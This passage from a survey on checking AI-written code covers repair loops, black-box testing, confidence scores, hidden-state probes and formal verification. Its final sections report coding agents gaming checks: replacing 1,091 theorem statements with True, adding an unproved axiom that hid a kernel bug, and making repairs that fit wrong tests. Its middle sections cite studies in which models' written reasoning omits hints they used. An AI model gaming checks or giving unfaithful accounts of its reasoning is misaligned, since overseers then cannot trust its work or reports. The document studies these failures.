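These gains are relative to a single attempt, and the same tests were used to produce the error messages and to judge the repairs. Arimbur separately compared repair with resampling, using similar numbers of tokens for each, and concluded that repair becomes more worthwhile as models become more capable. This agrees with the trend in Verma's results.

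There is no standard number of repair rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes one tool that stops after three and another that allows ten, and argues that researchers should justify the limit they choose. The same pattern of early gains appears outside code in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), where a model that repeatedly revised its answers to questions barely improved after the first revision.

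### Training a model to repair

Showing a model its failed tests and asking for a repair may not be enough to fix its code. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, tested this on four collections of contest problems using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model's first attempts solved 13.4% of the problems on average, and prompting it to repair them using the test results raised this only to 14.6%.

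FixAudit trains a model for two roles. As the Fixer, it repairs a program that fails a test. As the Auditor, it reads the repaired program and writes a new test intended to make it fail. The Fixer then receives that test. In training, the Fixer gets no reward if its repair makes the program fail a test it used to pass. With at most 20 calls per problem, FixAudit solved 34.7% of problems, while a system that used the same number of calls to write ten programs and ten tests solved 23.1%.

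Reading the program helps the Auditor. When it was given only the problem description, the average fell to 30.0%. FixAudit's advantage over the other system comes partly from an extra training stage, not only from repairing programs instead of resampling them. In that stage, the model learned from a stronger one to predict what programs output. Without it, the average was 27.6%.

### Coding agents over longer runs

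Most of these experiments involve one short program and a few rounds. Coding agents work on whole projects, where they can face a long log and have to choose which files to edit in each round. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) gave models the logs of software that failed to build after a move to a different type of processor. Several rounds of feedback improved most models' results substantially, but some models gained little or nothing from the third round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically edited files only in the first round, then rechecked the same files without changing them further, even though each round supplied a new log.

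SpecBench showed that a long run can also pass every visible test while much of the system is still faulty. Neither benchmark compared a long run with several shorter ones at the same cost, so the evidence on when an agent should start over still comes mainly from small problems.

### Repairs that do harm

A repair can fix one failing case without correcting the underlying error. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the program must find the integer nearest to X that is not on a list of excluded numbers, choosing the smaller one in a tie. The program considered only positive answers, although the problem also allowed zero and negative numbers. The Auditor found that when X is 1 and 1 is excluded, the program returned 2 instead of 0. The Fixer then changed the condition from "greater than 0" to "at least 0", which still ruled out negative answers.

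This makes the failing test pass, but the program still rejects negative numbers. If X is 0 and 0 is excluded, the answer should be −1, but the repaired program returns 1. The repair is correct only if the problem never permits such inputs. A more general repair would have removed the condition.

Repairs can also break something that worked. Shi and colleagues describe a program that should list the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The program used 2n + 1, which is always odd, so a sequence starting from any odd number above 1 never reached 1. Several repair methods corrected the formula but also moved the line that records each number, which dropped the final 1 from the list. Rerunning all earlier tests after each repair catches such damage only where a test covers the behaviour.

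The feedback may be wrong. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, October 2026) measured the effect on 119 security-sensitive tasks in five programming languages. Before any code existed, a model wrote two tests for each task, one of the required behaviour and one of a likely security weakness. If a program failed either test, the model could propose up to two repairs. The system kept a repair only if it passed a test that the previous version had failed and did not fail one that the previous version had passed.

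Five models wrote 2,975 programs, and the system kept repairs for 291 of them, each of which improved the result on the model's own tests. The benchmark's tests, which the models never saw, were then run on the versions before and after repair. Of the 291 repairs, 71 turned a faulty or insecure program into one that was both correct and secure, and 11 did the reverse. Most of the repairs, the remaining 209, made no difference to whether the program was both correct and secure.

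In one of the 11 cases, a function had to return the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists the contents of a directory. The original function did this correctly, but a generated test also expected the directory's own name in the output, which the command does not include. The model's repair added an invented entry with that name. The repaired program passed both generated tests, so the system kept it.

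Other repairs followed mistaken tests in less obvious ways. One security test expected ten bytes from a buffer that held five. Two repairs blocked an attack on web headers by rejecting every value that contained a space, including valid ones such as "gzip, deflate". The functional test tried only "en-US", which has no space, so it did not detect the error.

The loop still helped on balance. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 89.4% to 92.1%. The baseline had no repair, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Of the 71 programs that improved, 66 had initially failed the benchmark's functional tests, so the loop mainly restored required behaviour and seldom fixed only a security weakness.

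A system can reduce the harm by letting the model disregard a test. Tang and colleagues checked the Auditor's tests against reference solutions and found the wrong expected output in 24% of those for APPS and 29% of those for CodeContests. They therefore trained the Fixer to treat these tests as hints and based its rewards on separate, reliable tests. When they instead required it to pass the Auditor's tests, the average score fell from 34.7% to 31.1%.

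### When no test fails

A repair loop revises code only after a failure. ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 passed HumanEval's original tests, so a loop using those tests would have returned it unchanged after the first run.

Tang and colleagues describe a program whose fault is easy to see once someone looks for it, but which passed every test supplied with the problem. The program must find how far each lantern on a street has to shine to light the whole street. It checks the gaps between lanterns and the gap at the right-hand end, but not the one at the left. If the street is 10 units long and the lanterns stand at 8 and 9, the program returns 1, although the answer is 8. The repair loop could begin only after someone, or another model, wrote a test with all the lanterns near the right-hand end.

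Asking a model to review its code without running it is a weak substitute for giving it test results. In experiments by Chen, Lin and colleagues, GPT-4's score on code translation rose from 77.3% to at most 78.4% with self-review alone, but reached 90.4% when it could use test results. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first answers. The older Codex model did worse on MBPP after one form of self-review, falling from 61.4% to 57.6%.

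Current agents can run code and write their own tests, but they may not test for the right thing. Al Mamun and Uddin gave 48 of their tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 5.5. They asked it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and 94.2% of its programs behaved correctly. But on six of the tasks, all five of its attempts were insecure.

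## Can an outside observer find out why the model made an error?

In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, repairing one of Claude Code's insecure programs would not have stopped it from writing another for the same task. The cause of the fault remains in the model's weights, so a similar request may produce the same fault again.

Removing the needless set conversion from ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 doesn't tell us why the model wrote it. Programmers often convert a list to a set and back to remove duplicates, so the model may tend to write this whenever a request mentions duplicates. Or it may have failed to account for the first line, which had already removed them. The first explanation predicts needless conversions in many other programs, while the second predicts repeated steps of all kinds.

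An observer with black-box access can send any prompt and collect as many answers as they can pay for. Some providers also return the probability the model assigned to each token. The observer cannot see the model's internals and usually cannot see its training data either.

### Repeating the same request

The simplest experiment is to send the same request many times and count the mistakes. If a model makes a certain mistake in 5% of its answers, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in a sample of ten. A sample of about 60 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A mistake that appears in nearly every answer suggests a stable cause, but that cause could as easily be the wording of the request as the model.

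Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how the provider's hardware handles a request. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program may then differ too.

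In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked GPT-4o five times, at temperature zero, for a function that finds runs of adjacent numbers with a product of −15 in a circular list. The model wrote a correct program four times and a wrong one once.

### Changing the request

To find out what triggers a fault, the observer has to vary the request. Honarvar and colleagues do this systematically with the Turbulence benchmark, which consists of 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, inclusive. Positions 1 and 8 give one question, and positions 100 and 200 give another. The tests and the reference solution have the same blanks, so a computer can grade every version.

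All the questions from one template form a neighbourhood, and a programmer who can solve one of them should be able to solve the rest. In the 2025 journal version, the researchers put 100 questions from each template to 22 models, five times each at two temperatures, and collected 1.32 million answers. No model solved every question every time in more than 27 of the 60 neighbourhoods. The results for GPT-4o, one of the best, show the effect of temperature:

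| Result within a neighbourhood | Neighbourhoods at the default temperature | Neighbourhoods at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer correct | 13 | 26 |
| Every question solved at least once, but not always | 26 | 10 |
| Some questions solved, others never | 19 | 21 |
| No answer correct | 2 | 3 |

At temperature zero, GPT-4o had twice as many perfect neighbourhoods, but also slightly more neighbourhoods with questions it never solved. Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) saw the same pattern in *Turbulence*, an earlier study of five models. A low temperature makes both successes and failures more repeatable. In the larger study, lowering the temperature had little effect on the overall share of correct answers.

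The neighbourhoods in the third row are the most interesting, because they suggest that a particular number or character causes the model to fail. At its default temperature, Llama 3.1 405B wrote five correct programs to count the parts of a grid that contain exactly 107 numbers. When the number was changed to 111, all five programs it wrote were wrong, and the one the researchers reproduced left zeros out of the count.

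But five failures in a row can also happen by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question in a neighbourhood correctly, it would still fail about three of the 100 questions all five times. Repeating the two versions of the grid question many more times would show whether the number 111 matters.

Patterns that recur across templates and models are stronger evidence. Honarvar and colleagues found many errors when a range started at 0, or when its two ends were equal or one apart. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for a function that returns the positive numbers from position 0 to position 1 of a list. It wrote one that returns every whole number between the two values at those positions, so the list [4, 6, 8] gives [4, 5, 6] instead of [4, 6]. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method works with any model.

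The same approach could test an explanation of the fault in problem 58. Suppose we send the original request 100 times, then another 100 times without the requirement to remove duplicates. If the needless conversion appears 40 times with the requirement and twice without it, that is sound causal evidence that the requirement contributes to the fault, although it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

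An observer can also start from a known kind of fault and search for requests that produce it. *AI Code Generation Models* (Hajipour, 2024) automates this search for security weaknesses using only black-box access. A language model proposes prompts that may lead to insecure code, and the system checks the code that the model under test writes for them. The prompts also serve as a benchmark for comparing models. Because the search selects prompts for their bad results, the share of insecure code they produce is a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests lead to it.

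### Asking the model

A user can check a model's explanation of a fault against the program, as Olausson and colleagues did with GPT-4's explanations of its own bugs. An explanation of why the model introduced the fault is harder to check, because the user can't see the process it describes.

Researchers can get around this by planting a cause themselves. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) planted hints in the questions. When the models used a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

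Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal activity. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

These experiments show that a fluent and plausible explanation can omit the real cause, although none of them involved explaining a programming error and newer models may do better. A user can still test the explanation as a hypothesis. If it attributes the error to an ambiguous word in the request, the user can replace the word and repeat the request several times to see whether the error becomes rarer.

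### Confidence scores

Token probabilities give the observer slightly more access. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes several ways to turn them into a score for a whole program, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a program has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, a comparison sign, has a probability of 0.3:

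| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.96 |
| Geometric mean | 0.93 |
| Lowest probability | 0.30 |
| Product of all probabilities | 0.25 |

Both means average the doubtful token's probability with the others, so it no longer stands out. The product falls as a program gets longer, even if every token is right. The lowest probability is at the comparison sign, but it would be just as low if the model had split its probability between two equally good variable names. Token probabilities measure how expected the text is, which is only indirectly related to whether the program works.

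The user can also ask the model how confident it is. Either kind of score is well calibrated if, among programs with a score of 70%, about 70% are correct. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measure this partly with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)². Here p is the stated confidence, and o is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. They compare it with the score of a lazy forecaster who always states the overall success rate b:

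skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

If a model is right 70% of the time but always reports 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.27. A baseline forecast of 70% for every program scores 0.21, so the model's skill is about −0.3. If the model always reported 70% instead, it would be perfectly calibrated but have a skill of 0, because identical confidence scores don't help anyone decide which programs to check.

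Spiess and colleagues reported in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) that the models they tested were poorly calibrated. Rescaling the models' confidence scores to fit known results helped in some settings, but this requires programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect habits of language instead of real uncertainty, and that overconfidence makes developers more likely to accept insecure code.

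Researchers have not settled which of the two kinds of score is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which is not about code, shows that either can look better for the same answers, depending on how researchers compare the scores.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) samples several programs for a task and uses the share that pass the task's tests as the confidence score. This measures the model's success rate on the task, to the extent that the tests are correct. But anyone who has such tests can run them directly on the program they want to check.

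### Signs of correctness inside the model

With an open-weight model, researchers can also read the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a program will pass its tests. They usually score the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen passing program above a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

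Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a linear probe to predict whether a model's code would be correct from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For a small Qwen3 model and 444 contest problems, the probe reached an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.84.

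The probe may mainly be detecting how hard the problem is. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled for prompt length but not for difficulty. The probe also can't distinguish between two programs written for the same prompt, because it makes its prediction before either is written.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They averaged a model's hidden states separately over correct and incorrect programs, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". A new program gets a high score if its hidden state points in that direction. The model had to pick the one correct program from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

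In earlier work that they summarise, this kind of score identified correct programs better than token probabilities or stated confidence, with success rates of 41% to 63%. Better settings raised the rates to between 71% and 77% on BigCodeBench's library-heavy tasks, but only when the researchers fitted the direction on other BigCodeBench tasks. When they fitted it on the simpler MBPP problems, Mistral's rate fell from 73.5% to 36.3% and CodeLlama's from 71.2% to 41.3%.

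The direction transferred much better from MBPP to HumanEval, because the two benchmarks have similar problems. On HumanEval, one setting reached 79.1% for a Qwen model when the direction was fitted on MBPP, compared with 74.5% when it was fitted on HumanEval itself. The signal therefore seems to depend on the kind of task. No setting was best for all models and both benchmarks.

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the direction was picking up irrelevant differences, such as variable names, so they made pairs of programs that differed only in one planted fault. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on these pairs separated the two programs in new pairs of the same kind very well, but this did not carry over to choosing among model-written programs.

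Coding agents are a harder test because the program keeps changing. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the hidden states of two open-weight models during 22,714 runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Their probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code would pass all its tests. Moving a probe for full or partial success from one benchmark to the other lowered its AUC by only 0.04 to 0.09.

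Probes could also predict, slightly better than chance, whether the code would pass 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents anticipate their future edits. But the median run contained only two edits, so the code may often be unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that detected easy tasks would also do better than chance, however many steps ahead it predicted.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that an outside classifier may recover an answer that the rest of the model's computation cannot use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can change the internal activity and see whether the code changes with it.

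In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, into simpler components. They then strengthened one component that had been active more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Those percentages are consistent with fixing 11 of 272 wrong programs and breaking 17 of 116 correct ones, a net loss of six correct programs.

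Tahimic and Cheng suggest making the change only when another component predicts an error. That component's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its error predictions that are right, was 0.82. But if 272 of 388 programs were wrong, flagging every program would also score 0.82. By the same figures, the component flagged about 381 of the 388, so selecting programs with it would prevent few of the breakages.

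Removing the strengthened component broke 84% of the correct programs, and the model often wrote only comments or nothing. Removing an unrelated component broke 19%. The strengthened component clearly affects the model's ability to write code, but it does not necessarily control whether the code is correct.

### Can outside evidence identify the cause?

Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any machine and any finite experiment on its inputs and outputs, a different machine would have given the same results, so the results alone can't show which machine produced them. Some further experiment could tell the two machines apart, but yet another machine would fit those results too. A tester who knows a limit on the machine's complexity can do better, but for a large language model any such limit is far too high to be useful.

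Even unlimited experiments would not reveal the method that produced the outputs. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another can calculate n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every n, so testing their answers cannot show which one is running.

Outside experiments can still rule out explanations. In one Turbulence question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to add up a number's divisors between 3 and 4, inclusive, and wrote a function that always returns 0. It may have treated the ends of the range as excluded, or it may have treated any two consecutive numbers as having nothing between them.

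A tester can change the range to 3 to 5 and run the new function on 12. The right answer is 7, the sum of the divisors 3 and 4, but a function that excludes the endpoints returns 4. If the model consistently gets this right, the first explanation probably doesn't fully explain the error. The second remains possible, along with many accounts of how training produced the assumption and how the model computes it.

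For validation, though, a user may only need to predict failures, without knowing their cause. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and an alarm flags 80% of the wrong programs and 20% of the correct ones. An alarm with an AUC of 0.88 can perform roughly this well. A reviewer who reads only the 260 flagged programs will see 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The remaining 740 include 20 wrong programs, or 2.7%, which may be acceptable for a hobby website but not for a bank.

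When errors can be predicted but their cause is unknown, nobody knows when the predictions will stop working. Ribeiro and colleagues' direction worked well on familiar tasks but lost much of its value on new ones, and a user could not have foreseen this from the scores. If the researchers had known what the direction measured, they might have predicted where it would fail. Prediction is therefore enough for deciding which programs to check first, as long as someone keeps measuring its accuracy on the current kind of task, but it is a poor basis for skipping the checks on a new kind.

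Researchers with access to a model's internals can run experiments that an outside observer can't, but so far they haven't found the causes of the errors either. The studies of correctness signals used fairly small open-weight models, and the one intervention on those signals made the code worse overall.

Users who can't see inside the model that wrote their code can still use internal signals from another model. Gros and Devanbu fed generated code to a small open model and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict which lines would need editing. This worked even for code from much larger models, with a skill of about 0.2. The predictions can direct a reviewer to suspicious lines, but they are based on the second model's hidden states, so they are not evidence of why the first model generated those lines.

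### What a user can change

A user who finds a recurring fault can reword the prompt, add a check that catches it, or switch to another model. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples, but customers still can't see what the training changed. Correcting the original model is up to the provider.

The provider can also change the model without the user's involvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the researchers did not remove them before running it. Someone who saw only the score could have concluded that the model had become much worse at programming.

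Users can partly protect themselves by recording the model version, saving the prompts that exposed faults, and rerunning those prompts after every update. If a fault has disappeared, they may be able to drop the workaround for it. But failure rates measured on the old version no longer apply, and the new version may have faults that none of the saved prompts reveal.

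## Can proof replace testing?

In formal verification, someone states the specification in logic, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it on every permitted input. Unlike a measured failure rate, the proof still holds after the provider changes the model, because it is about the program and not the model that wrote it. By Rice's theorem, no tool can judge every program unaided, but checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, and a model can write the proof along with the code.

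The physicist Max Tegmark calls this vericoding in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small proof checker decides whether the proof is valid.

### How to verify a sorting program

A formal specification has two main parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states how the output must relate to it. For a function that finds the smallest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is not empty.

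Here is a first attempt at specifying a sorting program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition. Here it requires the output b to be in order, with no element greater than a later one. There is no precondition, because the program should sort any list of whole numbers.

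As in the property-based example, a program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. A second postcondition rules that out:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which elements occur and how often, but not their order. The output must therefore be a rearrangement of the input, and together the two postconditions allow exactly one output for each list.

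Selection sort meets this specification. It copies a to b and works through the positions of b from left to right. At each position i, counting from 0, it finds the smallest element from there onwards and swaps it into position i. A verifier cannot follow every round of this loop, because the list can have any length. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after each one. This loop has an invariant with three parts:

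- The first i elements of b are in order.
- None of them is greater than any later element.
- b is a rearrangement of a.

At the start, i is 0 and b is a copy of a, so all three parts of the invariant hold. Each round swaps the smallest remaining element into place at the end of the ordered part. By the second part of the invariant, that element is at least as large as those already there, so the ordered part stays in order. The swap only rearranges the list. After the last round, the ordered part is the whole list, so both postconditions hold. The verifier must also prove that the loop stops, which follows because each round leaves one fewer position.

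Without the second part of the invariant, the proof fails even though the program is correct. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a program is wrong. Much of the work of verification is finding invariants strong enough to prove that a correct program is correct.

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turn such claims into formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The author adds invariants and hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the author writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

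The user does not need to know why the model wrote a particular line or trust its explanation. If the specification is right and the checker is sound, the chance q that a sample is wrong but passes is zero, so a program that passes on the thousandth attempt is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. But if the model can also choose the specification, q is no longer zero, because it is easier to prove that a program meets a weak specification.

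The two postconditions for sorting don't limit running time, so a program that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order would satisfy them. But a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 77,000 years. In *Vero*, a benchmark of whole projects, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found five milder cases, in which coding agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification.

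### How well models write specifications, code and proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) measured the three skills separately and together. The benchmark has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The researchers wrote the specifications, Rust code and Verus proofs for 91 problems by hand. A coding agent then wrote most of the rest, using proof patterns from those 91. If the agent could not verify a problem within 20 minutes, an expert helped or took over, and the team dropped the problem if that took more than another 20 minutes.

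The code also had to pass the sites' own tests. A proof that this code meets the specification shows that the specification allows a correct solution, but the specification could still be too weak to rule out wrong ones. To check for this, the researchers collected wrong outputs by running deliberately faulty programs and altering correct outputs. They converted 85% of the postconditions into programs and ran them on these wrong outputs. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that experts had already reviewed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the impossible positions −9 and −8.

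Ten models then attempted each task once. The table shows the success rates of the four that did best on the full task, in per cent:

| Model | Specification from description | Code from description | Proof for given code and specification | All three from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6 | 94.1 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2 | 95.4 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
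| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3 | 93.8 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

These scores understate what an agent can do, because the models could not run the verifier and correct their work. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate at the proof was 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using Verus's error messages.

Agents have done much better than earlier methods on an older benchmark. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presented 161 problems in Lean. For each, a model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. The best method tested in that paper completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents that could use Lean as they worked, and the best completed 59.

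Errors in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80. When agents instead wrote their own specifications and proved programs correct against them, the best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the 157 problems without other defects. That figure counts only specifications judged to be valid readings of the description, but the agents did most of the judging.

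*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, relies mainly on tests to judge a model's specifications. It argues that the basic difficulties are much the same in Dafny and Verus. Success rates can still differ greatly between languages. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 76.4% of 157 VERINA problems in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus.

### Verified software of realistic size

Verifying large programs used to take a huge amount of work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that AI agents had built a C compiler in two weeks but could not yet prove it correct.

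By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million, which nobody has to read because the proof assistant Rocq checks them. The proof implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, however the processor's cores interleave their work. The project also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

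The agents needed a lot of expert direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about 160,000 words of prompts and had to supply most of the important abstractions. Without a precise goal, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas that brought them no closer to a proof. One agent missed a bug in the kernel and added an unproved axiom that hid it.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a project that needed less technical help. One expert directed agents that translated CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions gave technical direction. The agents had an existing proof to follow, so this was easier than verifying a new compiler. But GPT-6 Astra then added new optimisations and proved that the compiler was still correct.

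In *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026), agents wrote and verified new database software. For a standard set of queries, this cost $3,219 and produced code 5.7 times as fast as the widely used database DuckDB. An earlier system that also used a language model but relied on tests gave wrong answers for 16 of the 28 kinds of query in the study.

The agents in *Vero* worked with much less help and had at most 90 minutes per project. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it missed often depended on invariants shared by many parts of a project. Even so, writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle, as the long machine-checked proofs AI systems now produce in mathematics also suggest.

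### Does proof only move the problem?

The main objection to relying on proof is that the specification may be wrong. A verifier can't detect this because it compares the program with the specification, not with what the user wanted. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it that excluded some valid characters and allowed any result for capital letters. The verifier accepted this specification, and also accepted `ensures true`, which every output satisfies.

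It is hard to say how often models write such specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications that models wrote for HumanEval's problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted a wrong one. Only 28% of the best model's specifications passed. But the models could prove that experts' specifications accepted all the correct outputs in only 30% of cases, so many of the failures probably reflect weak proving rather than bad specifications.

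A specification written to fit existing code can also copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that had let incorrect programs pass. In one part of the study, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 that followed the program's error and 12 that were merely too weak, and in another part it wrote 21 and 13. This is a good reason to write the specification before the code, or at least without looking at the code.

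People make these mistakes too, as the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER show. Sosso and colleagues traced 48 of them to how CLEVER expressed a condition in Lean. In 15 cases, CLEVER used "and" where it should have used "if". Suppose a specification should require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. If it instead requires that the list is not empty and the result is its largest element, no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

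Trying to prove a program correct often exposes a specification that is impossible to satisfy, but a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. The agent using Claude certified programs against 34 of CLEVER's faulty specifications. *Vero* lets agents report a faulty specification by proving that no program can satisfy it, but this method cannot catch specifications that are too weak.

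In a large project, serious mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. The first audit of the CompCert translation found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the code had still compiled without errors. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether the work was finished. It pointed out that their crash-recovery theorem was vacuous, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

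The final xv6 theorem has a gap much like the one in the first sorting specification. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on running xv6 to check that it responds.

### Is a specification easier to review?

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) replies that an engineer can review a 25-line specification much more easily than 5,000 lines of generated code. This is plausible for sorting, where the same two postconditions apply to simple and highly optimised programs alike, but less convincing for small programs in general. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code and 26 lines of specification, and Xie and colleagues say that postconditions are hard to judge by reading alone.

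The xv6 theorem isn't short either. It depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a standard model of the processor with another 21,212. Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the system may print, and most of the rest describe the hardware. Other projects could reuse the hardware definitions, but someone still has to check them.

A very short specification may leave out something important. Lean (2026) presents a theorem about a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI system had translated into Lean. The theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this without compressing anything. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which provides evidence about behaviour that the theorem doesn't cover.

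The reply is strongest when one carefully checked specification serves many programs. Lao and Trummer wrote a formal definition of part of SQL, the standard language for database queries. A conventional program uses this definition to turn each query into a specification that the agents cannot change. The definition could still contain mistakes, but correcting a mistake would improve the specification of every query it affects.

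Many other requests can't be completely specified. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software, including a messaging program. Proof could show that parts of it would not crash, but not that its interface was smooth or attractive. Proof also can't help with the earlier request for a less cluttered web page until someone decides what "less cluttered" means. If a program uses an outside service, such as a payment company, a proof that the program behaves correctly has to assume that the service works as documented.

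Philipp's project also shows why tests remain useful. One agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely, but combined two values in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. The code passed every proof check because the specification did not mention the order. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another case, an encryption function was correct only for its smallest security setting, and standard test values for the larger settings revealed the fault.

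### What lies outside the proof

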